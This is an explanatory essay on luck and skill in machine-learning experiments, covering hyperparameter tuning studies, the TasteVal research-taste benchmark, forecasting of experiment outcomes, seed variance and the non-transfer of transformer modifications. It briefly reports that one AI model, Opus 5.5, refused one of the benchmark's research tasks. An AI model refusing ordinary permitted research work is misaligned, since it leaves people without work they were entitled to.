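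The study's comparison with chance unfairly favours the participants. The researchers trained 320 random configurations, which averaged 41.8 per cent accuracy, while the participants' final configurations averaged 55.9. But the participants tried about 15 configurations each and submitted the one they liked best. They should be compared with the best of 15 random configurations, which on average beats 15/16, or 94 per cent, of all random configurations. The random accuracies had a standard deviation of 24.3 points. If they followed a bell curve, the best of 15 would average about 84 per cent, and the best of only two would roughly match the participants' average. The bell curve probably overstates the top scores, since there is a limit to how accurate this small network can be. A random search would also have had to fit into two hours, and the participants' average includes the novices. Even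 so, Anand and colleagues show that experienced people tune better than inexperienced ones, but they don't show that experienced people beat a program that picks settings at random.

Most of the experienced participants began by leaving all 11 optional settings at their defaults, whereas novices started changing them at once. Everyone who began with the defaults finished above 50 per cent. With five possible values for each setting, keeping the defaults reduces the number of initial combinations from 30.5 billion to 625. Defaults also reflect other people's trial and error, so a person who keeps them benefits from runs they never made. This part of the black magic would fit into one sentence of advice, as Domingos said of much folk knowledge. A follow-up study could give novices that advice and test how much of the gap between them and experienced participants disappears.

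Participants could also label each value they chose with a reason. More experienced participants used the label "It is just a guess" less often (rank correlation −0.58). However, the labels are weak evidence, because novices attributed 22 per cent of their values to past experience, which they didn't have. They apparently took that label to mean their earlier tries in the experiment.

The groups may also have differed in more than experience. The researchers recruited novices from other subjects through posters and email lists, and experienced people through a deep learning course. Some of the experienced group's advantage could come from general training in programming or mathematics. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they tested only one network on one task.

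### Research taste, measured in processor-hours

Tuning a fixed network is a small part of a researcher's job. Practitioners call the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments, and to read the results correctly, "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part that concerns experiments. It supplied the problem and compared 20 AI models with human experts on how well they designed experiments and learned from the results.

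The person or model under test plays the Researcher, who describes each experiment in ordinary language and never writes code. A separate AI system, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, and it is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. The Researcher has 40 hours of processor time on a single H100, a processor widely used for training. Separating the two roles keeps the Researcher's programming ability out of the measurement. It seems to lower scores little, if at all, since Opus 4.8 scored about the same when it did both jobs as when it directed the Coder.

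Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that future models cannot learn the answers from the internet. They published another task that they had decided not to use. In this task, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens of web text in nine languages for training a small language model, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages. The available text includes about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. If every language gets an equal share of 55.5 million, the model will train on all the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher has to decide whether that much repetition is worthwhile and which junk pages to throw out.

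Because the real tasks are secret, outsiders cannot check whether they resemble research or happen to suit AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn say the tasks are easier to score than most work at leading laboratories and use far less computing power.

The study recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid each of them to read up on the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's result was its average over six runs per task, so the comparison favoured the experts by setting the best of about three people against a typical model run. But the experts were at a disadvantage in other ways, because they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, and they had to get used to the Coder. A checking program rejected more than five of their experiment descriptions per attempt,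 usually for being too vague, compared with one rejection every two runs for the best model. However, rejected experiments used no processor time, and the experts' descriptions improved as they went along.

The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = processor-hours the experts needed for a score ÷ processor-hours the model needed for the same score.

Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker one's final score and charge the weaker one for all 40 hours. Suppose the best expert finishes with a score of 1, and the model passes 1 after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model finishes at only 0.6, which the expert reached after 8 hours, it is 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2. (For the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn make the comparison with another strong model, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result.)

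Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and the multipliers often differed enormously between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also did better than the experts, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better.

Opus 5.5's final score was only 1.14 times the experts'. A model can be more than twice as fast and finish only slightly ahead if extra hours bring little improvement, as in this invented case:

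| Processor-hours used | Expert's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The model finishes 10 per cent ahead but reaches the expert's final score in half the time, so its multiplier is 2. If its scores rose by another 0.1 throughout, the multiplier would be 4. This may help explain why the two trends Jaffe and Sherburn report are so far apart. The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. The multiplier is the better guide to how much time a laboratory could save, while final scores are the better guide to the quality of the results.

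The older models in the test provide the best evidence that human skill is more than patience. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, typically found one workable solution and then tried different hyperparameters for it, much like the OpenML users who adjusted settings for a hundred runs without ever trying oversampling. Its multiplier was 0.07, meaning the best experts needed less than three hours to match what it achieved in 40 hours. The experts did better by choosing more promising things to try.

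None of them did it by inventing a new technique, so taste on these tasks meant choosing well from published work. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to compare the submissions with the literature. Of the experts' submissions, 72 per cent combined known techniques, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe and 8 per cent altered a known component. With the model, the two researchers found no wholly new component in these submissions or in 540 by AI models.

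### Which of two ideas will win?

Researchers would save even more time if they could predict which ideas would work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which method had performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

LoRA and prompt tuning show why it is hard to predict which of two methods will work better. Both adapt a large language model to a new task with relatively little computing and leave its original weights unchanged. LoRA adds small sets of trainable numbers inside the network's layers, while prompt tuning trains a short string of numbers that goes before the user's text. One could argue that LoRA should do better because it can change the calculation at many points, or that prompt tuning should do better when examples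 are scarce because it has fewer numbers to fit and so is less likely to memorise the examples' peculiarities. Both arguments are sensible, and the result can depend on how many trainable numbers each method gets. Wen and colleagues mention this pair to explain why they compared only methods tested in the same paper.

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts on language models and assigned five to each of five topics, with 45 pairs in all. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement. They competed against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that the researchers had trained further on 6,000 older pairs and combined with a program for searching the literature.

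| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert in each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Specially trained GPT-4.1 | 29 | 64.4% |

A coin would get 50 per cent, so the majority vote looks worthless, but 45 pairs are too few for much confidence. The usual margin of error for a proportion p from n cases is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

The experts were right on 22 of 45 pairs. The 95 per cent margin of error is 14.6 percentage points, which gives an interval from about 34 to 63 per cent, so the experts as a group could have moderate foresight or none. The trained model got seven more pairs right. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 5 points in the experts' favour to 36 in the model's. A pair-by-pair comparison could narrow that interval, but Wen and colleagues'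 claim that the model won "by a large margin" is too strong.

The best experts' score of 60 per cent is no evidence of foresight, because Wen and colleagues identified the best expert in each topic from the same pairs on which they then reported the score. If five people each flip a coin for nine pairs, the luckiest of them will get about 69 per cent right on average, which is more than the best experts got.

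The experts did agree with one another more often than chance. On average, 75.1 per cent of individual judgements matched the majority, compared with the 69 per cent expected if five people flipped coins. The experts apparently shared some ideas about what makes a method good, and those ideas were wrong about as often as they were right. Wen and colleagues suggest that one of these ideas was a preference for mathematically complex methods. In a set of pairs where the more complex method had lost, people often picked it.

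The paper doesn't make clear whether the 45 pairs were unusually difficult. Its introduction calls them a "challenging" subset, but its description of the experiment says only that the researchers sampled them from five popular topics. The trained model was right on 77 per cent of the full set of 1,585 pairs. At that rate, it would get 29 or fewer out of 45 only about 4 per cent of the time, so these pairs were probably harder than average, at least for the model. The experts might have done better on the other pairs.

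The recorded winner may also not be the better method. Researchers often tune their own method more thoroughly than its rivals, which can make equally good methods appear to differ by a point or more. The result then depends on which method was tuned more thoroughly, so an expert who judges the methods correctly can still predict the wrong winner. The trained model could have an advantage if it learned to recognise the sort of method that authors promote. Wen and colleagues tested for several such shortcuts, including a preference for newer ideas, and found that the model relied on them little, but they don't claim to have ruled out every shortcut.

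They also tried the model on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, whose results it could not have seen. It got 21 right, or 63.6 per cent. The same formula gives an interval from 47 to 80 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used a much larger set of 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. A small model trained on the outcomes of other pairs picked the more successful idea in 77.1 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5, a much larger model without that training. Published results therefore contain patterns that a forecaster can learn. The study included no human experts, so it doesn't show whether people have learned those patterns.

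### How much will one change help?

Someone deciding what to run next needs to know how much better one method is than another, because an improvement may be too small to be worth pursuing. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to predict numerical scores. They started with working solutions to eight old competition tasks, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Three AI models proposed and implemented changes to these solutions, half meant to improve the score and half meant to look reasonable but make it worse. This produced 269 usable ideas with known results. For each idea, the forecasters saw the existing code, its score, the idea and the exact change to the code, and predicted the new score.

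The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49. R² is the square of the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual changes, and it measures how much of the variation in one goes with variation in the other. Four invented ideas show how it works:

| Idea | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −1 |

When both columns average zero, as they do here, R² is the square of the sum of the products, divided by the product of the two sums of squares. The products add up to 2, the squared actual changes to 4 and the squared predictions to 2, so R² = 2² ÷ (4 × 2) = 0.5. This forecaster is about as good as Opus 5.5. It correctly identifies one good idea and one bad one, and predicts zero for the other two.

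A forecaster with an R² of 0.49 can save a team a lot of work. Suppose predicted and actual changes follow bell curves with correlation r, which is the square root of R², or 0.7 here. An idea whose prediction is one standard deviation above average will then turn out, on average, 0.7 standard deviations above average. The best of 20 ideas lies about 1.87 standard deviations above average. A team that runs only the idea with the highest prediction can therefore expect 0.7 × 1.87 = 1.31 standard deviations, or 70 per cent of what the best idea would have given. To do as well without a forecast, it would have to run six or seven randomly chosen ideas and keep the best. For the weakest forecaster, Kimi K3, with an R² of 0.13, the share is 36 per cent.

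The 70 per cent is a share of the best idea's advantage over the average idea, which may itself do harm. Suppose the delivery firm has 20 ideas whose effects on its average error have a standard deviation of half a minute. The best idea would be about 0.93 minutes better than the average one, and the idea with the highest forecast would be about 0.65 minutes better. If the average idea increases the error by 0.2 minutes, choosing the idea with the highest forecast would reduce the error by about 0.45 minutes.

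Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82 per cent of the ideas. Always answering "worse" would have been right for at most about 57 per cent. Most of the ideas changed the score only slightly, and the direction of such small changes may depend on chance. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so nobody knows how well a perfect forecaster could have done.

They also conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because the line through each model's predictions is too flat, but a flat line doesn't show this. The invented forecaster above has a line with a slope of only 0.5, although its predictions are right on average: ideas it rates +1 gain 1, and ideas it rates 0 average 0. Any forecaster that is uncertain but right on average in this way will produce a flat line, with a slope equal to its R². For Opus 5.5, an actual change of 1 goes with an average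 prediction of 0.61, and this slope is higher than its R² of 0.49. Dividing 0.49 by 0.61 shows that when it predicted a change of 1, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so if anything it exaggerated the changes.

The models predicted results much better on some tasks than on others. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 on the toxic-comment task and 0.39 on the dog-breed task. Some ideas had an obvious reason to work, which made their effects easy to predict. One task was to predict whether people who asked strangers online for a free pizza would get one, and one idea was to add a column naming the giver, where known. A named giver meant that the request had succeeded, and Opus 5.5 correctly predicted a huge improvement. Such large changes count heavily in R². In the dog-breed task, another model proposed a tenfold increase in a penalty on large weights, expecting it to do harm. Opus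 5.5 agreed and predicted a large drop in the score, but the score rose considerably.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested similar forecasts on 1,173 experiments from their own tasks. Each forecaster saw the earlier experiments in the same attempt, along with their scores. They divided each forecast's error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. If scores typically changed by 0.15 and the forecast missed by 0.06, the resulting error was 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 0.4.

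Predicting a repeat of the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting a repeat of the best score so far gave 0.561. Some error is unavoidable because training again with a new random seed changes the result. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate from repeated runs that this unavoidable error is at least 0.211. The best models have closed only about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, although the best of them gets results faster than the best human experts on the same set of tasks.

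### Good stories and good forecasts

Researchers also have to choose among their own ideas. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six AI models read recent papers and propose 415 small experiments. The models estimated the probability that each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they judged them to be. Another system then ran all the experiments, including the lowest-ranked.

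Kanke scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 otherwise. The models averaged 0.192. Always forecasting the rate at which such experiments passed would have scored 0.240, so the models had some ability to predict the results.

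The models' rankings of their own ideas were less convincing. A model's first choice among its five experiments matched the top choice of a panel of other AI models in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But the experiment the model had written down first matched about as often, so the models may have been ranking their ideas largely in the order they generated them. Since AI models also did all the judging, the study doesn't show how human researchers would have chosen, or whether they would have agreed with the panel.

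Researchers who propose an experiment usually explain why it should work. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help an AI forecaster. In one of its studies, the experiments were changes to a model that predicts how chemicals behave in laboratory tests. With an explanation, two forecasts of the same experiment differed by 64.5 per cent less, but the average error fell only from 0.0206 to 0.0204. An explanation written for a parallel run with a different seed had nearly the same effect. Similarly, the experts in Wen's study agreed with one another more often than chance would produce but were still wrong half the time. Agreement among researchers who constantly explain their results to each other may therefore be poor evidence that they understand those results.

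### Skill with feedback and prediction without it

It may seem odd that people who tune models well should be so poor at predicting which ideas will work. A little arithmetic makes it less so. Suppose a builder considers 15 changes, each of which raises or lowers the score by one point, regardless of the others. The builder can test each change and keep only those that help, or must make all 15 without testing:

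| Share of changes that help | Gain with testing | Gain without testing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no foresight) | 7.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 9 | 3 |
| 80% | 12 | 9 |

A builder who can test changes but has no foresight gains more than twice as much as one who picks good changes 60 per cent of the time but cannot test them. Testing accounts for most of the gain, for the same reason that random search succeeds. A little foresight still helps, and the benefit could become large over a career of tuning.

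The table may also explain why intuition feels stronger than it is. The builder who is right 60 per cent of the time ends up with a much better model and nine changes that worked, but someone choosing blindly would have had seven or eight. Irpan describes practitioners who develop a feel for the settings but can never guarantee success, and this builder fits that description well.

In four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed some of the feedback by hiding the scoring rule and the scores, so the Researcher had to devise its own measure of progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but a drop is what one would expect if much of the skill lies in using feedback.

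Wen's experts also faced an unusually hard kind of forecast. Researchers drop most hopeless ideas before they become papers, so both methods in a published pair have usually survived somebody's judgement already, and the test could miss any skill experts have at rejecting hopeless ideas. The experts also had to judge new methods with no record of how they behave, whereas someone choosing a learning rate has probably trained similar networks before.

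The evidence that people have weak foresight is weaker than the evidence that they have skill. It rests on 45 pairs, and the interval for the experts' accuracy reaches 63 per cent. Bansal and colleagues tested no people, and the forecasting part of TasteVal had no human baseline either. None of these studies tested both skill and foresight in the same people. An experimenter could do so with little extra effort by asking participants in a tuning study to write down a predicted score before each run.

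Feedback can also mislead because scores vary between identical runs. The strongest human experts in TasteVal used their first experiment to measure this variation, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment with a different seed. A builder who doesn't measure the variation will keep some changes that scored better only by luck, and will go on believing that they work.

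## What happens when the same training is repeated or slightly changed

A team can find out how much of a score is luck by training the same configuration again with a new random seed. Researchers have also changed one other thing at a time, such as the learning rate, the wording of a question, or the code used to build the model. Some of these changes hardly matter, while others can reverse a conclusion.

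### Ten thousand seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard trained a small network 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Each run took 30 seconds. Accuracy averaged 90.02 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 per cent. Picard remarks that researchers have published at selective conferences on the basis of a difference that large.

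Picard calls the extreme seeds "black swans", but a bell curve would produce much the same range. The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve lie about 7.7 standard deviations apart on average, or 1.77 points here, while two seeds picked at random typically differ by a quarter of a point. A team that trains once will therefore usually get a typical score, but one that makes many small changes and keeps the best result is also drawing many seeds, even if unintentionally.

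Longer training didn't reduce the spread, which stayed the same in a further 500 runs after accuracy had stopped rising. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, Picard trained each of three models 50 times, and each model's best and worst runs were less than half a point apart. These runs all began from already trained weights, so they probably understate the variation.

The seed is only one source of chance variation in results. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks. The random split of examples into training and test sets had the biggest effect. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as repeating the hyperparameter search.

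Many careful teams tune the hyperparameters once, on one split of the data, then train with several sets of starting weights and report the average. Averaging removes the effect of chance in the starting weights, but not in the split or the hyperparameter search. Bouthillier and colleagues found that a hundred repetitions of this kind were at best about as informative as two repetitions of the whole process. They recommend changing the split, the data order and the starting weights together in every run. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they also repeated the search each time.

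### How many runs it takes

Suppose method A scores one point higher than method B on average, and each method's score has a standard deviation of one point across random seeds. If a team trains each method once, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points, and the worse method scores higher 24 per cent of the time.

With k runs of each method, the averages have to differ by at least

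1.96 × √((σ_A² + σ_B²) ÷ k)

before the team can reasonably rule out chance, where σ_A and σ_B are the two standard deviations. With both equal to 1, this threshold falls below one point at k = 8. But the measured difference will itself vary around one point, so with eight runs each it will miss the threshold about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of reaching it, the team needs k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, or 16 runs of each method.

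| Runs of each method | Chance that the worse method has the higher average | Chance that the better method wins by enough to rule out luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 11% |
| 4 | 8% | 29% |
| 8 | 2% | 52% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 81% |

Halving the difference between two methods quadruples the number of runs needed to tell them apart, so detecting a half-point difference would take 63 runs of each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) does the same calculation for the reinforcement learning of language models, where it measured a standard deviation of about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99, and the paper says almost nobody does that many.

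A team can often use fewer runs by giving both methods the same seed and comparing them pair by pair, because a seed that raises one method's score may raise the other's too. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did this with a model of 3 billion weights, testing whether it helps to train first on artificial strings of brackets. The ordinary model scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds, and the extra stage added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Three pairs are fairly convincing here because the gain is much larger than its variation between pairs.

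### Language models and their reinforcement learning

Pre-training, in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text, gives fairly repeatable average scores. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 such runs in *PolyPythias*, using ten random seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model in which the loss had spiked.

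When training is repeated with slight changes, a model's scores on single benchmarks vary more than its average across many. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a model's training on three different sets of text. The score on one benchmark ranged from 63.1 to 64.8 per cent, but the average of ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, because chance gains on some tasks cancel losses on others.

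Very little randomness is enough to cause the remaining variation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, the last figure would have been 0.0105. Each standard deviation comes from only five runs, but the results suggest that either change alone produces most of the variation.

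Models that differ only in their seeds can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, two models gave the same answer to about 62 per cent of questions.

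Reinforcement learning is usually less repeatable, and researchers knew this before it was commonly used to train chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running animal ten times with the same algorithm and settings. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. There are 126 such splits, and the paper shows only one, so a typical split may look less dramatic. Still, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every paper Henderson's group reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

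A recent example comes from *Why2Speak* (2026), which compared two rewards for training a model, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning. It measured how far the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning:

| Seed | Reward for accuracy | Reward for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | +0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| 3 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

A team that ran only seed 2 would have concluded that the faithfulness reward was far better, while a team that ran only seed 3 would have preferred the accuracy reward. One likely reason the results differ so much between seeds is that in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers, so a few lucky answers early on change what it practises later.

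The variation isn't always this large. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion weights and under 0.5 for those with 32 billion, and the settings ranked in the same order with every seed. By contrast, *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which let AI agents try to improve a language model, found a standard deviation of 6.9 points on coding after training by one agent. The average over three seeds was 63.9, against 65.0 before the training, so nobody could tell whether the training had helped or harmed. Builders have to measure the standard deviation for each project rather than take it from another paper.

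### The border between success and failure

In the delivery firm's one-weight example, the error shrinks if the learning rate is below 0.25 and grows if it is above. The border is a single point, which we can find with school algebra. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, drew the border for a network with two layers and 272 weights.

He gave each layer its own learning rate and plotted the rates on the two axes of a map. He then trained the network once for every point on a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, which took nearly 17 million runs for one picture. In the basic version, every run had the same starting weights and data and lasted 500 steps. The map is blue where training converged and red where it diverged. He zoomed in on part of the border between the colors about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

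A smooth curve looks straighter the closer one gets, but the border on these maps kept showing new detail over more than ten powers of ten in scale. A shape with new detail at every scale is called a fractal, and its dimension measures how crowded the detail is. One can find the dimension by covering the border with small boxes and counting how many times more are needed when their width is halved. A smooth line needs twice as many, a filled area needs 4 times as many, and a fractal line needs 2^D times as many, where D is its dimension. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) lists Sohl-Dickstein's values, which run from 1.17 to 1.98. At 1.55, one of these values, halving the width multiplies the number of boxes by about 2.9.

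Near the border, a tiny difference between two runs can grow at every step. Suppose two learning rates differ in the twelfth decimal place, and each step doubles the gap between the two sets of weights. After 40 steps the gap is about a trillion times as large, so one run may diverge while the other settles down. Far from the border, the twelfth decimal doesn't change the outcome, and both runs succeed in the blue region, where a step might halve the gap, or both fail in the red region.

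A fractal border does not require a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced fractal borders by adding regular bumps to a simple loss, once the bumps were large enough to make the loss non-convex. The border is not fractal everywhere. Sohl-Dickstein notes that when the first layer hardly learns, the problem reduces to linear regression, for which exact formulas describe the training.

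The maps probably exaggerate the problem in everyday training. People don't set learning rates to ten decimal places, and if a run diverges, they can usually lower the rate and move away from the border. But according to Sohl-Dickstein, the best settings typically lie near the edge of instability, so a search for the lowest loss tends to lead back there. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* reports fractal-like borders in small transformers too. Neither paper establishes how often these borders cause failures in large training runs.

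### Equal scores, different models

Suppose that in the delivery firm's records, rain and heavy traffic always occurred on the same days. A model that adds ten minutes for rain and one that adds ten minutes for heavy traffic will get identical scores on any test set drawn from those records. On the first dry day with heavy traffic, their predictions will differ by ten minutes. Both models fit the data equally well, so which one the firm gets may depend on the random seed.

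D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on data like the training data. Those models may behave differently on other data. In one case, the researchers trained ten copies of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random starting weights in the last stage of training. The researchers then tested them on pictures from a type of camera that the training data didn't include.

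The copies differed more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Two of them gave equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but differed clearly in reliability on the fifth. Only 287 pictures came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set, and results from small samples vary more. D'Amour and colleagues allowed for this and found that sample size alone was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

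Their experiment with 50 image classifiers avoids that problem because the altered test set had as many pictures as the original. The classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ordinary scores did not reliably predict the pixelated ones, so choosing the classifier with the best ordinary score could not be relied on to find the best one for pixelated pictures.

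Underspecification differs from a fault in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer system that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any copy trained on those pictures would probably use the ink and do badly without it. With underspecification, one copy may work in the new clinic while another fails. The remedy is to test the model under the conditions in which people will use it, which in the retinal case means collecting pictures from the new camera.

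### Asking the same model again

A language model's score can change from one test to the next even when its weights are fixed, because the model usually chooses each word partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of its benchmarks has only 30 mathematics problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The 15-point figure is puzzling, because the standard deviation on 30 problems can't exceed about 9 points if chance affects each problem separately. It may describe a wider measure of spread. Averaging repeated tests reduces this noise, and repeating a test takes far less computation than repeating the training.

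The wording of a question matters as well. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changes in formatting alone, such as different spacing or punctuation between parts of a prompt, could move the accuracy of one Llama 2 model by up to 76 points on a task. More recent work suggests that some of this variation comes from how the answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. Scores varied much less when another language model judged the answers than when a program looked for an exact form of words. If the program accepts only "B", a model that correctly replies "the second option" gets no credit, and a builder could easily mistake this scoring error for a strange weakness in the model.

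### Improvements that don't travel

A technique that really improves a network should also work in somebody else's code. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in a single codebase at Google and trained nearly all of them with the same hyperparameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small changes, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in that same codebase.

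Narang and colleagues considered whether they had made mistakes. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 more configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, but the standard transformer had reached 2.182 after the same number of steps. They concluded that many improvements probably depend on details of the original code or task.

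One retuned design is weak evidence that tuning wasn't the problem. The shared hyperparameters suited the standard transformer, and Rahimi and Recht had argued that architectures and training methods become adapted to each other. Narang and colleagues reply that a useful change should work without special settings. That is reasonable to expect if you want to adopt the change, but a change that needs them may still be an improvement.

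Shazeer's changes, which he had credited to divine benevolence, passed the test. One of them, SwiGLU, lowered the loss from 2.182 to 2.127 early in training, while repeated runs varied by only about 0.005. Shazeer co-authored the study and had helped write the codebase, so the setting was favorable to his changes. Even so, his unexplained changes held up better than many that came with an explanation.

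Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes and a model of 1.2 billion weights. Across three runs of the unchanged model, the average score on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the unchanged model's mean, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between.

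Testing more changes makes a false success more likely. If none of the 19 changes had any effect and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 62 per cent of the time. Zhao's group therefore made the standard 19 times stricter, and two changes still passed. With one of these, HybridNorm, training later diverged in a model with 3 billion weights. This happened with all three seeds at nearly the same point in training, which suggests a systematic cause rather than bad luck.

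Even two survivors may be too many. The calculation treats the standard deviation as exact, although it is estimated from three runs. Zhao and colleagues also compared three runs with three runs for the other survivor, Softpick, and found a difference that chance would produce about 0.5 per cent of the time. With 19 useless changes, the chance that at least one would look that good is 10 per cent.

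Their results with the larger model are more encouraging than their title. All seven promising changes that finished training at that size beat the unchanged model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The comparison rests on one run of the unchanged model, which may have scored low by chance, but scores seldom vary that much when pre-training is repeated, so several of the changes probably do help a little. Softpick, which a builder would have chosen from the smaller model's results, fell from first place to sixth, and a combination that had ranked seventh came first.

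### How luck becomes a rule

Suppose 40 teams each try the same trick, training once with it and once without. The standard deviation between runs is one point, and a team publishes only if its score rises by at least two points. The outcome depends surprisingly little on whether the trick works:

| True gain from the trick | Teams that publish | Average published gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 40 | 2.6 points |
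| 1 point | 10 of 40 | 2.8 points |

Readers will see three papers that seem to independently confirm that the useless trick has a large effect, but no results from the other 37 teams. Sculley and Rahimi's "Winner's Curse?" warns that the same bias can occur within a single team.

People's own experiments then support the published rule. Of those who copy the useless trick and compare one run with it to one run without it, half will see their score go up, and the rest may well blame their own code. The trick becomes part of the standard recipe, and after that few people train without it to see whether it matters.

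*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five random seeds on a range of language tasks and found that none was generally better, contrary to what it calls a "common belief" that the seed 42 gives better results than others.

Researchers can catch such mistakes directly by repeating their own training recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes how a team compared ways of fine-tuning a language model, assuming that the same recipe would give the same score twice. When the team finally varied only the seed, it found that training caused about twice as much uncertainty as the 3.4 points either way that it expected from a test of 1,000 questions. By its own account, it had been reporting differences too small for its method to measure.

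## Predicting large models from small ones

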